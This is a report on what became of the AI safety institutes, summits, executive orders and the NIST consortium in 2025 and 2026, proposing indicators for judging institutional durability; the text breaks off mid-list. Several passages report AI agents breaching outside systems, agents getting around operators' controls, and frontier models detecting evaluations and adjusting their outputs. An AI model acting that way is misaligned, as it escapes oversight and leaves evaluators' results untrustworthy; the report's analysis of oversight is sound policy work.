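# What endured of AI safety institutions and practices through the 2025 retreat

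## The institutions built in 2023 and 2024, and the rival readings of their fate

In 2023 and 2024, governments, AI companies and scientists built a first set of institutions to manage the risks of advanced AI. These included state bodies that test AI models, company policies on dangerous capabilities, two international summits, an American executive order and an international scientific report. They were based on a view that many governments and leading developers shared at the time, that advanced AI may pose severe risks and that someone should test it before release. This report calls that view the 2023 consensus.

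In 2025 much of the political support for that position disappeared. President Donald Trump revoked the American order on the day he took office, the next summit shifted its focus to economic opportunity, and the British and American testing bodies both dropped "safety" from their names. The subject regained attention in 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems during tests, and regulators and members of Congress responded. People who follow these institutions disagree about how much of the original set survived, partly because what each part was based on varied widely, from a federal statute to an informal agreement.

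### What existed at the end of 2024

Nearly all of it concerned frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the limit of current general capability. Because that limit keeps moving, lawmakers tend to define it by a numerical threshold, usually more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

The sequence began at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and assigned the developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including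 testing. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Even at its height, the consensus was stronger on the danger and the need for testing than on rules. The declaration was not binding and relied on goodwill.

The declaration does not mention testing institutes. The plan to test models came from a smaller session on the second day, where leaders of ten countries and the EU, without China, met executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. According to the chair's statement of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants backed pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer evaluate a model before its public release. The developer gives evaluators access to the model, they try to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards, and they report the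 results while the developer can still make changes. The participants called their plan a shared ambition. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give early access had not yet done so by late April 2024.

They owed that access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched at the summit. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers were explicit that the institute would not regulate, designate any system as "safe", or take responsibility for release decisions. It grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, sat inside a ministry and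 had no statute of its own, so it depended on money and political favour.

The institute also housed the secretariat of the scientific report. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to a "State of the Science" review of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings, and the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. The report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. A first version appeared before the next summit (Tech Monitor, 2024). The report depended on its British hosts, on the countries that sent advisers, and on academics willing to write it.

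The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

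Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had a firmer legal basis. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. The company had to tell the government about the training run, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests, but Section 4.2 did not require any model to pass a test. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity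 of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would need 10^6 seconds, between eleven and twelve days, to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations for models.

A second summit followed in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers were more specific about loss of control than those at Bletchley had been, recognising that a frontier model might gain the ability "to evade human oversight", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed to launch an international network on the science of AI safety, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024). The network linked the testing institutes and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. It depended on members' willingness to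 cooperate, and most of them had no regulatory power. The EU's AI Office was an exception because the AI Act lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but those powers had not taken effect by the end of 2024.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, made their own commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed these voluntary commitments and added that regulation would have to accompany them. According to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),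 more companies had joined by February 2025.

A duty is binding if a public authority can compel someone to perform it or punish them for failing, and voluntary if only reputation and conscience enforce it. Almost everything in this inventory was voluntary, with the reporting rules of Executive Order 14110 as the main exception. But binding duties do not necessarily last. The next president cancelled the order with a signature, while a voluntary testing programme with a budget and a few dozen engineers may continue for years under ministers who give it little attention.

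### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

The first entries below cover the 2025 retreat, in which political support for the 2023 consensus faded from US federal policy and the international summits.

- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service notes.
- February 2025: At the AI Action Summit in Paris safety shrinks to a side event, by Kore and Dhawan's account, and the UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
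- June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- December 2025: The institutes' network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes effect, as Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service.
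- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, and Republican senators block two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) record in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
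- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring describe in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).
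- October 2026: The Force's head promises a risk assessment within 120 days, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress; House members from both parties then found an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
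- 31 December 2026: The Accord's signatories have until this date to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors, by the account of the Czech outlet iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Four readings of what happened

The bleakest reading is that the 2023 consensus collapsed and its institutions collapsed with it. A declaration, a company promise and an executive order all last about as long as the people in charge want them to. On this view, most of the inventory had only political backing to sustain it, and Vice President JD Vance was withdrawing that backing when he told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Kore and Dhawan come near this reading without using the word collapse. They ask whether the institutes' approach is still relevant once the summits have moved on, and they quote Michael Birtwistle of the Ada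 Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who feared that the UK institute's new remit would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

Someone who believes the institutions collapsed can accept that the offices and staff remain, and attribute this to inertia. They should then expect budgets to shrink as they come up for renewal, and developers to stop sharing unreleased models once nobody important asks them to. They should also expect the decline to continue through the incidents of 2026, with politicians issuing statements but very little testing taking place.

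Others see quiet institutionalization, in which a practice comes to rest on law, budgets, staff and routine, so that it continues without its founders' support. Some people predicted this at Seoul. In the UK government's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said the company commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards. The best evidence for this reading now is the overlap between what companies promised in 2024 and what some American states require. Tam, who does not argue for this reading himself, lists a Californian duty to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. California's is a transparency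 law and does not set a safety standard that models must meet.

In federal policy, the Congressional Research Service similarly finds that certain tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order Trump had rescinded less than a year and a half earlier. If the work was institutionalized, it should have continued through 2025, when it had few champions in Washington, and it should also continue after the alarm of 2026 fades. The other readings give no particular reason to expect both.

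Conversion means redirecting an existing institution to new purposes while keeping its organization and skills. On this view, the testers kept their jobs and their access to models, but their work changed from safety to national security. The Congressional Research Service sees "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. Safety here includes aligning a model with human values, and security includes protecting AI from cyberattack. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos complained that the British institute had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias. Someone can also accept this reading and approve of the change. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the British institute's new name, called it "the logical next step".

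The June 2026 order is the strongest evidence for conversion. It provides for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capability. A model that was good at deceiving its operators but could not hack would seem to fall outside it. But security work was there from the start. The UK government's founding paper of 2023 lists misuse by malicious actors first among the evaluation priorities, and ministers argued that only governments could run tests that touch on national security. A long list of hacking tests is therefore weak evidence of conversion. If conversion is the right reading, other subjects, such as societal harm and perhaps loss of control, should drop off the list, and fewer people outside government should get to read the results.

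On the last reading, revival, the institutions were failing until the incidents of 2026 restored demand for them. Its central observation is that pressure from some federal agencies intensified after a wave of breaches by autonomous AI systems, as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down AI systems just two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. The podcast host Rob Wiblin emphasizes public opinion. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, and he expects the range of measures that both parties can support to keep growing. The revival reading also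 claims that the older institutions had been failing, which Wiblin does not.

An exit poll often cited as evidence of revived demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because its question combined AI with data centers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56% of voters called the two a crucial or major factor in their vote, but many people who object to a data center next door may have no view on testing frontier models. Anyone who thinks incidents revived demand must also explain the June order, which came seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure. Either the order was a minor measure, or the revival began earlier, with the alarm about models' hacking ability that Crowell & Moring consider the order's cause. The distinctive prediction of this reading is that, if demand came from incidents, neglect should return after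 a quiet year or two.

A complete list of the models that UK AISI and CAISI tested in each quarter from late 2024 to the end of 2026, with the subject of every test, would help distinguish the four readings. Under collapse, the number of models tested would fall in 2025 and stay low. Under institutionalization, it would hardly change when the politics did. Conversion would leave the number about the same but change the subjects, while revival would mean few tests in 2025 and early 2026, then a rapid increase. The answer could also differ between institutions, since a summit series can collapse while a testing institute converts and a state legislature writes into law what companies had only promised.

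## How to tell whether an institution has lasted

The four readings differ on the facts and on what it means for an institution to last. An office can keep its staff after losing its purpose, or continue the same work under a different name. Sociologists and political scientists have studied both cases for decades, mostly in agencies and reforms unrelated to AI.

### Why some institutions outlive their founders

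The American sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished organizations from institutions in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). An organization, in his terms, is a tool that people set up to do a job and will drop when they find a better one. It becomes an institution when people value it beyond the technical needs of the job. Staff identify with it, outsiders rely on it, and closing it would feel like a loss even if someone else could do the same work. In a testing institute, signs of this might include engineers who turn down better-paid jobs to stay, or members of parliament who defend its budget without a minister asking them to.

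Selznick also knew that survival can compromise an agency, which may take on the goals of the people it had to win over. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for power and regional development that needed allies in a region suspicious of Washington. The agency won them by giving established farm organizations a large say in its agricultural programme, and it ended up defending their aims, sometimes against other reformers in the same government.

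In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms through the years after Congress passed them. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Few people had a strong interest in protecting the result, and later Congresses restored tax breaks. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and that reform lasted. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered the market, and Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Restoring regulation would have meant writing off those investments and building a new agency. Patashnik argues that passing a reform does little to secure its future. A reform outlasts its original coalition if people invest on the assumption that it will stay, if it creates groups with a stake in it, and if reversing it becomes expensive.

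This carries over to AI fairly directly. A developer that has hired a safety team and built secure access for outside testers would lose part of what it spent if testing stopped, and an auditor who sells safety checks has a reason to lobby for them. But investment can also work against a practice. A developer that has planned its release schedule on the assumption that nobody outside will test its models has a reason to oppose outside testing.

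Neither account covers institutions that change while they survive in much detail. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that gradual changes can transform an institution as thoroughly as a sudden break. In layering, politicians keep the old rules but add new ones, which may slowly take over. For example, a classified federal review of models' hacking ability could gradually displace a general programme of voluntary tests. Drift occurs when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. A legal threshold of 10^26 operations would drift if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Streeck and Thelen also describe conversion, the subject of one of the four readings.

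Detailed written procedures may not protect an institution against conversion, even though they leave a new government less room for interpretation. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) presents a formal model of governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, standard procedures make violations easier to detect, but a successor can also learn from them exactly what will pass review, and so how to redirect an agency without visibly breaking a rule. This result applies to testing institutes only by analogy, but it is a reason not to treat a firm legal basis as enough by itself.

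### Eight indicators

The eight indicators below are this report's own, drawn from these authors' arguments. None of these authors wrote a checklist for AI institutions, and nobody has validated the indicators.

The criteria of legal basis and penalties draw on Patashnik's point about how hard a reform is to reverse. A statute is harder to reverse than a promise because repealing it takes votes rather than a press release. Money and staff measure investment, and so does access to models, because developers give up time and secrecy to provide it. Checking for continuity of work helps detect drift and conversion. Independence guards against the bargain that Selznick found in Tennessee, and a change of leadership tests whether anyone besides the founders wants the institution. The effect on release decisions is less grounded in theory, but it shows whether pre-deployment testing served its purpose.

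| Indicator | Measure and data source | Lasting | Hollowed out | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rank of the instrument behind the practice (statute, order, ministerial decision, promise); official gazettes | Same rank as before, or higher | Text still in force, but officials delay or waive the duties | Repeal with no replacement |
| Money and staff | Yearly budget after inflation, number of technical staff; appropriations, accounts | Within a fifth of the earlier level, or above it | Money continues but technical posts stay empty, or the budget falls by half | No budget line |
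| Continuity of the work | Number and subjects of tests, guidelines and reports; publications | Similar subjects at a similar rate | Whole subjects disappear, or results no longer reach outsiders | No output for a year |
| Access to models | Share of major releases that outsiders examined beforehand, and for how long; developers' model reports, testing agreements | Most leading developers give access early enough to act on the results | Access comes late, lasts days, or covers few developers | No developer gives access |
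| Effect on release decisions | Documented cases in which a finding changed or delayed a release; model reports, testimony | Several cases, from more than one developer | Tests continue but releases go ahead unchanged despite serious findings | Developers release without waiting for results |
| Penalty for non-compliance | Power to punish, and its use; statutes, enforcement records | An authority has acted on a breach, or plainly could | Known breaches bring no action | Repeal of the penalty |
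| Independence from the tested party | Who pays the evaluator and who clears its findings; contracts, publication terms | The evaluator controls its own conclusions | The developer selects the tests or edits the results | Only self-assessment remains |
| Survival of a change of leadership or government | Work done a year after the founders left; dated records | New leaders continue it | The office remains and the work stops | New leaders close it |

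The cut-offs are rough. The theory gives no reason to set the margin at a fifth of a budget, and many cases will fall between columns. Classifying an institute whose budget drops by a third, for example, would require a judgment about what it stopped doing.

The scores also need a baseline, which here is the end of 2024. Most of the original institutions had no power to punish anyone at that point, so the right entry for them under penalties is "never had". Marking it "ended" would count a weakness of the 2023 design as damage from the 2025 retreat. The two problems need different remedies, because restoring the 2024 arrangements would not add penalties that were never there.

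Adding the eight scores into a total would be a mistake. Someone who mainly worries that a company will release a dangerous model may give the effect on release decisions more weight than everything else in the table. Someone who expects the danger to come in ten years, and wants a state that still employs competent testers by then, will care more about staff and continuity. The two could agree on every score and still disagree on whether the institution has lasted in the sense that matters to them.

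### How the choice of indicator can decide the answer

Institutions tend to look as if they collapsed when judged by their names and mandates, since both leading institutes have been renamed and Biden's order has been revoked. Their functions and output make it look more likely that they lasted, because engineers kept testing models through most of the same period. Even practical indicators can conflict for a single institution. The American institute, which has been renamed twice, has the same budget as in 2024 but has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

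There is a good case for giving little weight to an institution's name, since names are easy to change and officials may change one to protect the institution's work. Names became even less informative in 2026, when an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. After such an order, counting how often "AI safety" appears in federal documents would mostly measure whether agencies were following the order.

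But a change of mandate affects later work by influencing who applies for jobs and which projects managers can justify, and these effects take time. Reports published in the first year after the change often come from projects that began before it. Judging an institution by its name therefore tends to overstate the loss at first, while its output tends to understate it. The two measures should agree more closely after two or three years, when the old projects have ended and new staff have chosen their own. For changes that began in early 2025, the end of 2026 is slightly too early to rely on output alone.

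### Rating the institutions on six dimensions

Another approach is to ask how good an arrangement is, whatever its history. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six ways of governing AI, or models for doing so, on six requirements from political theory. The requirements were legitimacy (the arrangement justifies its decisions publicly), accountability (someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences), corrigibility (an outside authority can correct or halt the AI system), non-domination (affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (authority sits at a suitable level of government), and institutional resilience (the arrangement would withstand the failure of one part). Each arrangement was graded strong, adequate, strained or failing on each requirement.

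Rost gave UK AISI no "strong" grades. He rated it adequate on accountability, because it publishes reports and its testing software and answers to a parliamentary committee, and adequate on subsidiarity, for its part in international coordination. He rated it strained on legitimacy, because it lacks a statute and its remit has been narrowed; on non-domination, because developers can withdraw cooperation and the institute has no recourse; and on resilience, because nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Its only failing grade was for corrigibility, because it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release.

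For comparison, AI companies' voluntary commitments failed on four dimensions, and the American regulator of medical devices failed on none. Rost's corrigibility grades for the commitments and UK AISI look inconsistent. He graded the commitments "strained", a step above UK AISI, because companies can correct their own models. But he was asking whether *external* mechanisms can correct the system, and by that test the commitments should do no better than UK AISI. He concedes that a reviewer could reasonably grade them as failing.

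Rost acknowledges that he was the only rater, that he designed the framework himself, and that six cases cannot show causes. The arrangements for the most capable models are also the youngest and least formal, so the ratings cannot show whether capable models are hard to govern or these particular institutions are weakly built. He offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

The ratings also describe a single moment, which limits what they can show about durability. UK AISI never had the power to block a release, so a failing grade on corrigibility doesn't mean it has declined since 2024. The resilience rating is the most relevant to durability, but even there Rost was judging how the institute would cope if it lost support. To measure change, someone would have to apply the same questions to the institute as it stood in late 2024 and compare the grades.

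Rost's reasons are more useful here than his grades. He treats the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, as a partial safeguard because others could keep using it if the institute closed, which is close to what Patashnik means by investment. He also cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and he reports that such models adjust their outputs when they do. If this problem gets worse, an institute could keep its budget, access and rate of testing while its results became less informative each year. That would be drift, and most of the eight indicators would not show it. Anyone using the continuity indicator should therefore check whether testers have updated their methods as well as how many tests they ran.

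### A worked example: the NIST consortium

The US AI Safety Institute had a companion body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which companies, universities and nonprofits help NIST work out how to measure AI systems. NIST described the consortium in two official notices about two and a half years apart. Some of the wording is identical, so the changes are easy to see.

NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gave members the task of building "a new measurement science" to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. Biometric Update reported that NIST sent members a revised research agreement in March 2025 that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It kept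 the phrase about measurement science but changed the purpose to promoting "the development and use of AI".

NIST's invitations to new members show the same change in more detail. In 2023 NIST asked for expertise in seventeen areas, and by October 2026 it asked for eleven. It dropped safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. Governance and explainability stayed on the list, with the words "super intelligence" in front of them.

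The work itself changed less than the vocabulary. The 2023 agenda had nine tasks, including guidelines for developers, tests for capabilities that could cause harm, testing environments, red teaming, ways to authenticate digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI. In July 2026 NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* promised that much of the earlier work would continue and described six task groups:

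- draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements
- tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts
- gaps in the science of evaluation
- misinformation, information leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models
- templates for documenting data, models and tests
- chemical and biological security, a group from the old consortium that NIST was restarting

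Most of this would have fitted the 2023 agenda. Red teaming no longer has its own group. The title of the group on language models still mentions bias. NIST runs that group with a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the group's stated goal is to make such models useful for intelligence analysis.

The consortium's legal basis survived. The 2023 notice took its priorities from Biden's executive order, but NIST cited statutes on cooperative research and AI standards as its authority. The section on AI standards came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the same act that NIST named in 2026. When Trump rescinded Biden's order, NIST could therefore attach the consortium to Trump's own order of January 2025 and to his AI Action Plan. On this indicator the consortium has lasted, but the statutes also made it easy to convert, because they let NIST run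 a consortium on AI measurement without tying it to the safety agenda of 2023.

Membership is the nearest substitute for money and staff, because members contribute people, data and models. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports about 200 members at the launch and about 280 by May 2026. This growth does not by itself show that the consortium lasted, because the larger figure counts organizations that joined on the old terms, and NIST then required them to sign an amended agreement. The number that signed would be better evidence.

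The consortium does worst on continuity. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had slowed or stopped. The need to restart the chemical and biological group also implies that the group had stopped meeting. It is hard to say how much activity was lost because, according to FedScoop, NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since it was established. The 2025 retreat alone therefore cannot explain the secrecy. "Hollowed out" is a fair score for the period before August 2026.

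There have been some signs of recovery since then. In October 2026 NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov reports that the consortium's Task Group 8, which works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, gave feedback on them. The six groups that NIST described in July did not include one on this subject. The subject would clearly have counted as a safety concern in 2023, but someone who searched the consortium's new agenda only for the word "safety" would have missed it.

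The consortium was never independent of the companies whose systems it helps to measure, since they could join it from the start. But its members can now speak less freely. NIST once published statements that members wrote when they joined, including one from a healthcare alliance that said it was excited to help advance AI safety. Under the amended agreement, members may describe their role only in a paragraph that NIST wrote, and NIST wants to review opinion pieces before publication. A member who thought the new agenda neglected safety would find it hard to say so publicly as a member.

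The tests of access to unreleased models, effects on release decisions and penalties for developers hardly apply to the consortium, because it develops methods and does not approve products. The remaining test is the change of government, which the consortium survived with a new name, a narrower list of expertise and a long interruption. Conversion describes this better than collapse. The case for quiet institutionalization is weaker, because work that had become routine should not have needed a restart.

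## What governments dropped and restored in orders and summit declarations

NIST could rename its consortium and narrow its purpose because presidents had changed the policy it worked under in a handful of orders and plans. The summit declarations changed over the same years. Together, these texts show fairly exactly what governments withdrew in 2025 and what Washington restored in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of what happened next, because an order records only what a president told officials to do. Other records are needed to show whether the officials did it and whether any company responded.

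### The duties that ended in January 2025

The reporting duties in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined these as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and were good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

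Companies had to report the results of red teaming based on guidance that NIST would write. Until NIST wrote it, they had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This left a sizeable gap, because a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

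In the same order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, building on an order that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. The Energy Department was to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Agencies had to assess every year how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable, and take steps towards making at least some of NIST's risk guidance mandatory for infrastructure operators.

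All of this lost its basis on 20 January 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is unclear how much reporting stopped that day, because Commerce was still turning the duty to report into a permanent regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that surveys defence industries, had proposed a rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau had not adopted a final rule when Biden left office, so Trump cancelled the order before reporting had become a settled routine that companies or officials might have defended.

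Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The new order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of the order he had revoked.

Section 5 of Trump's order matters more for the institutions. Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it, so Trump told three advisers to review every policy, regulation and action that rested on it. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. Anything the advisers did not object to could stay. This gave people a chance to keep work they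 could describe as contributing to national security or competitiveness. That was fairly easy for government testing of frontier models but not for work on bias, since the order also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

### What the Action Plan kept

Executive Order 14179 gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI policy documents, begins with deregulation. It describes Biden's order as the start of "an onerous regulatory regime" and recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. Trump later went further against state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. The plan also recommends that NIST remove references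 to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework.

But the plan also called for CAISI, the American testing institute, to work with developers and lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended hiring leading AI researchers into the government, holding at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods, and adding AI to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents.

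They admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed a military research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. A safety researcher could have written much of this in 2023, but the reason they gave was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake.

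The government's page for the *AI Action Plan* lists the evaluation of frontier models under international diplomacy and security, alongside export controls and the sale of American AI to allies. The plan bases its argument for testing on the American lead in AI. If the United States has the most capable models, their dangers indicate what its adversaries will soon have. The same section gives CAISI the new job of looking for backdoors and other hostile behaviour in foreign systems, and elsewhere the plan calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

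The strictest recommendation on severe risk concerns biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to get synthetic DNA and similar material from providers that screen both the order and the customer. The recommendation includes enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration objected to regulating AI developers but was willing to impose rules on laboratories that someone might misuse with a dangerous model's help. Screening would be useful whatever happens to AI policy, but the recommendation places no duty on AI developers.

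The plan changed little for developers because it consists of recommendations to agencies. Its passage on national security evaluations includes no recommendation to test models before release, and relies on the kind of cooperation that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to with the institute in 2024. The plan is good evidence that senior officials still wanted a testing body six months after the revocation, which counts against the simplest version of the collapse reading. It also supports the conversion reading, since it drops misinformation and diversity as concerns but keeps weapons and hacking.

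### Four summits, more signatures and weaker texts

The summit texts became weaker as more countries signed them. At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries warned of catastrophic harm and asked developers to test for it. In Seoul, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU went further. They agreed to work on shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless someone took precautions, and to discuss proposals before the next summit in France. China attended but did not sign. Companies also promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit.

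The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which about sixty countries, including China and India, supported. Its priorities include wider access to AI, competition, employment and energy use. The signatories praised the earlier summits for their safety work and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but did not ask which companies had kept them. They set no thresholds for severe risk and did not call for testing before release.

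The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement and gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, and the prime minister's spokesman replied that he was not aware of the American reasons. On the stated reasons alone, the British refusal is poor evidence of a retreat from safety, because Britain wanted the statement to go further on national security, a subject it had put on the agenda at Bletchley.

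A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than eighty countries endorsed the *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The declaration covers safety mostly under the heading of secure and trustworthy AI, which governments are to encourage through technical tools and voluntary measures led by industry. At the summit, developers separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve evaluation in more languages. Both would help countries whose languages get little attention from developers, but they address a different subject from the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

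Although the United States signed the declaration, it has not returned to the 2023 consensus. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could endorse the declaration without contradicting himself because it creates no governing body and imposes no duties. On the continuity indicator, the summit series counts as hollowed out because it still meets, with more members than before, but its declarations no longer include the work on thresholds. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and a mention of the Seoul thresholds there would be an early sign of recovery.

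### The June 2026 order and its secret threshold

The US government began a partial return to testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer systems. It includes a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 covers frontier models and describes roughly the following process.

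1. National security and other agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
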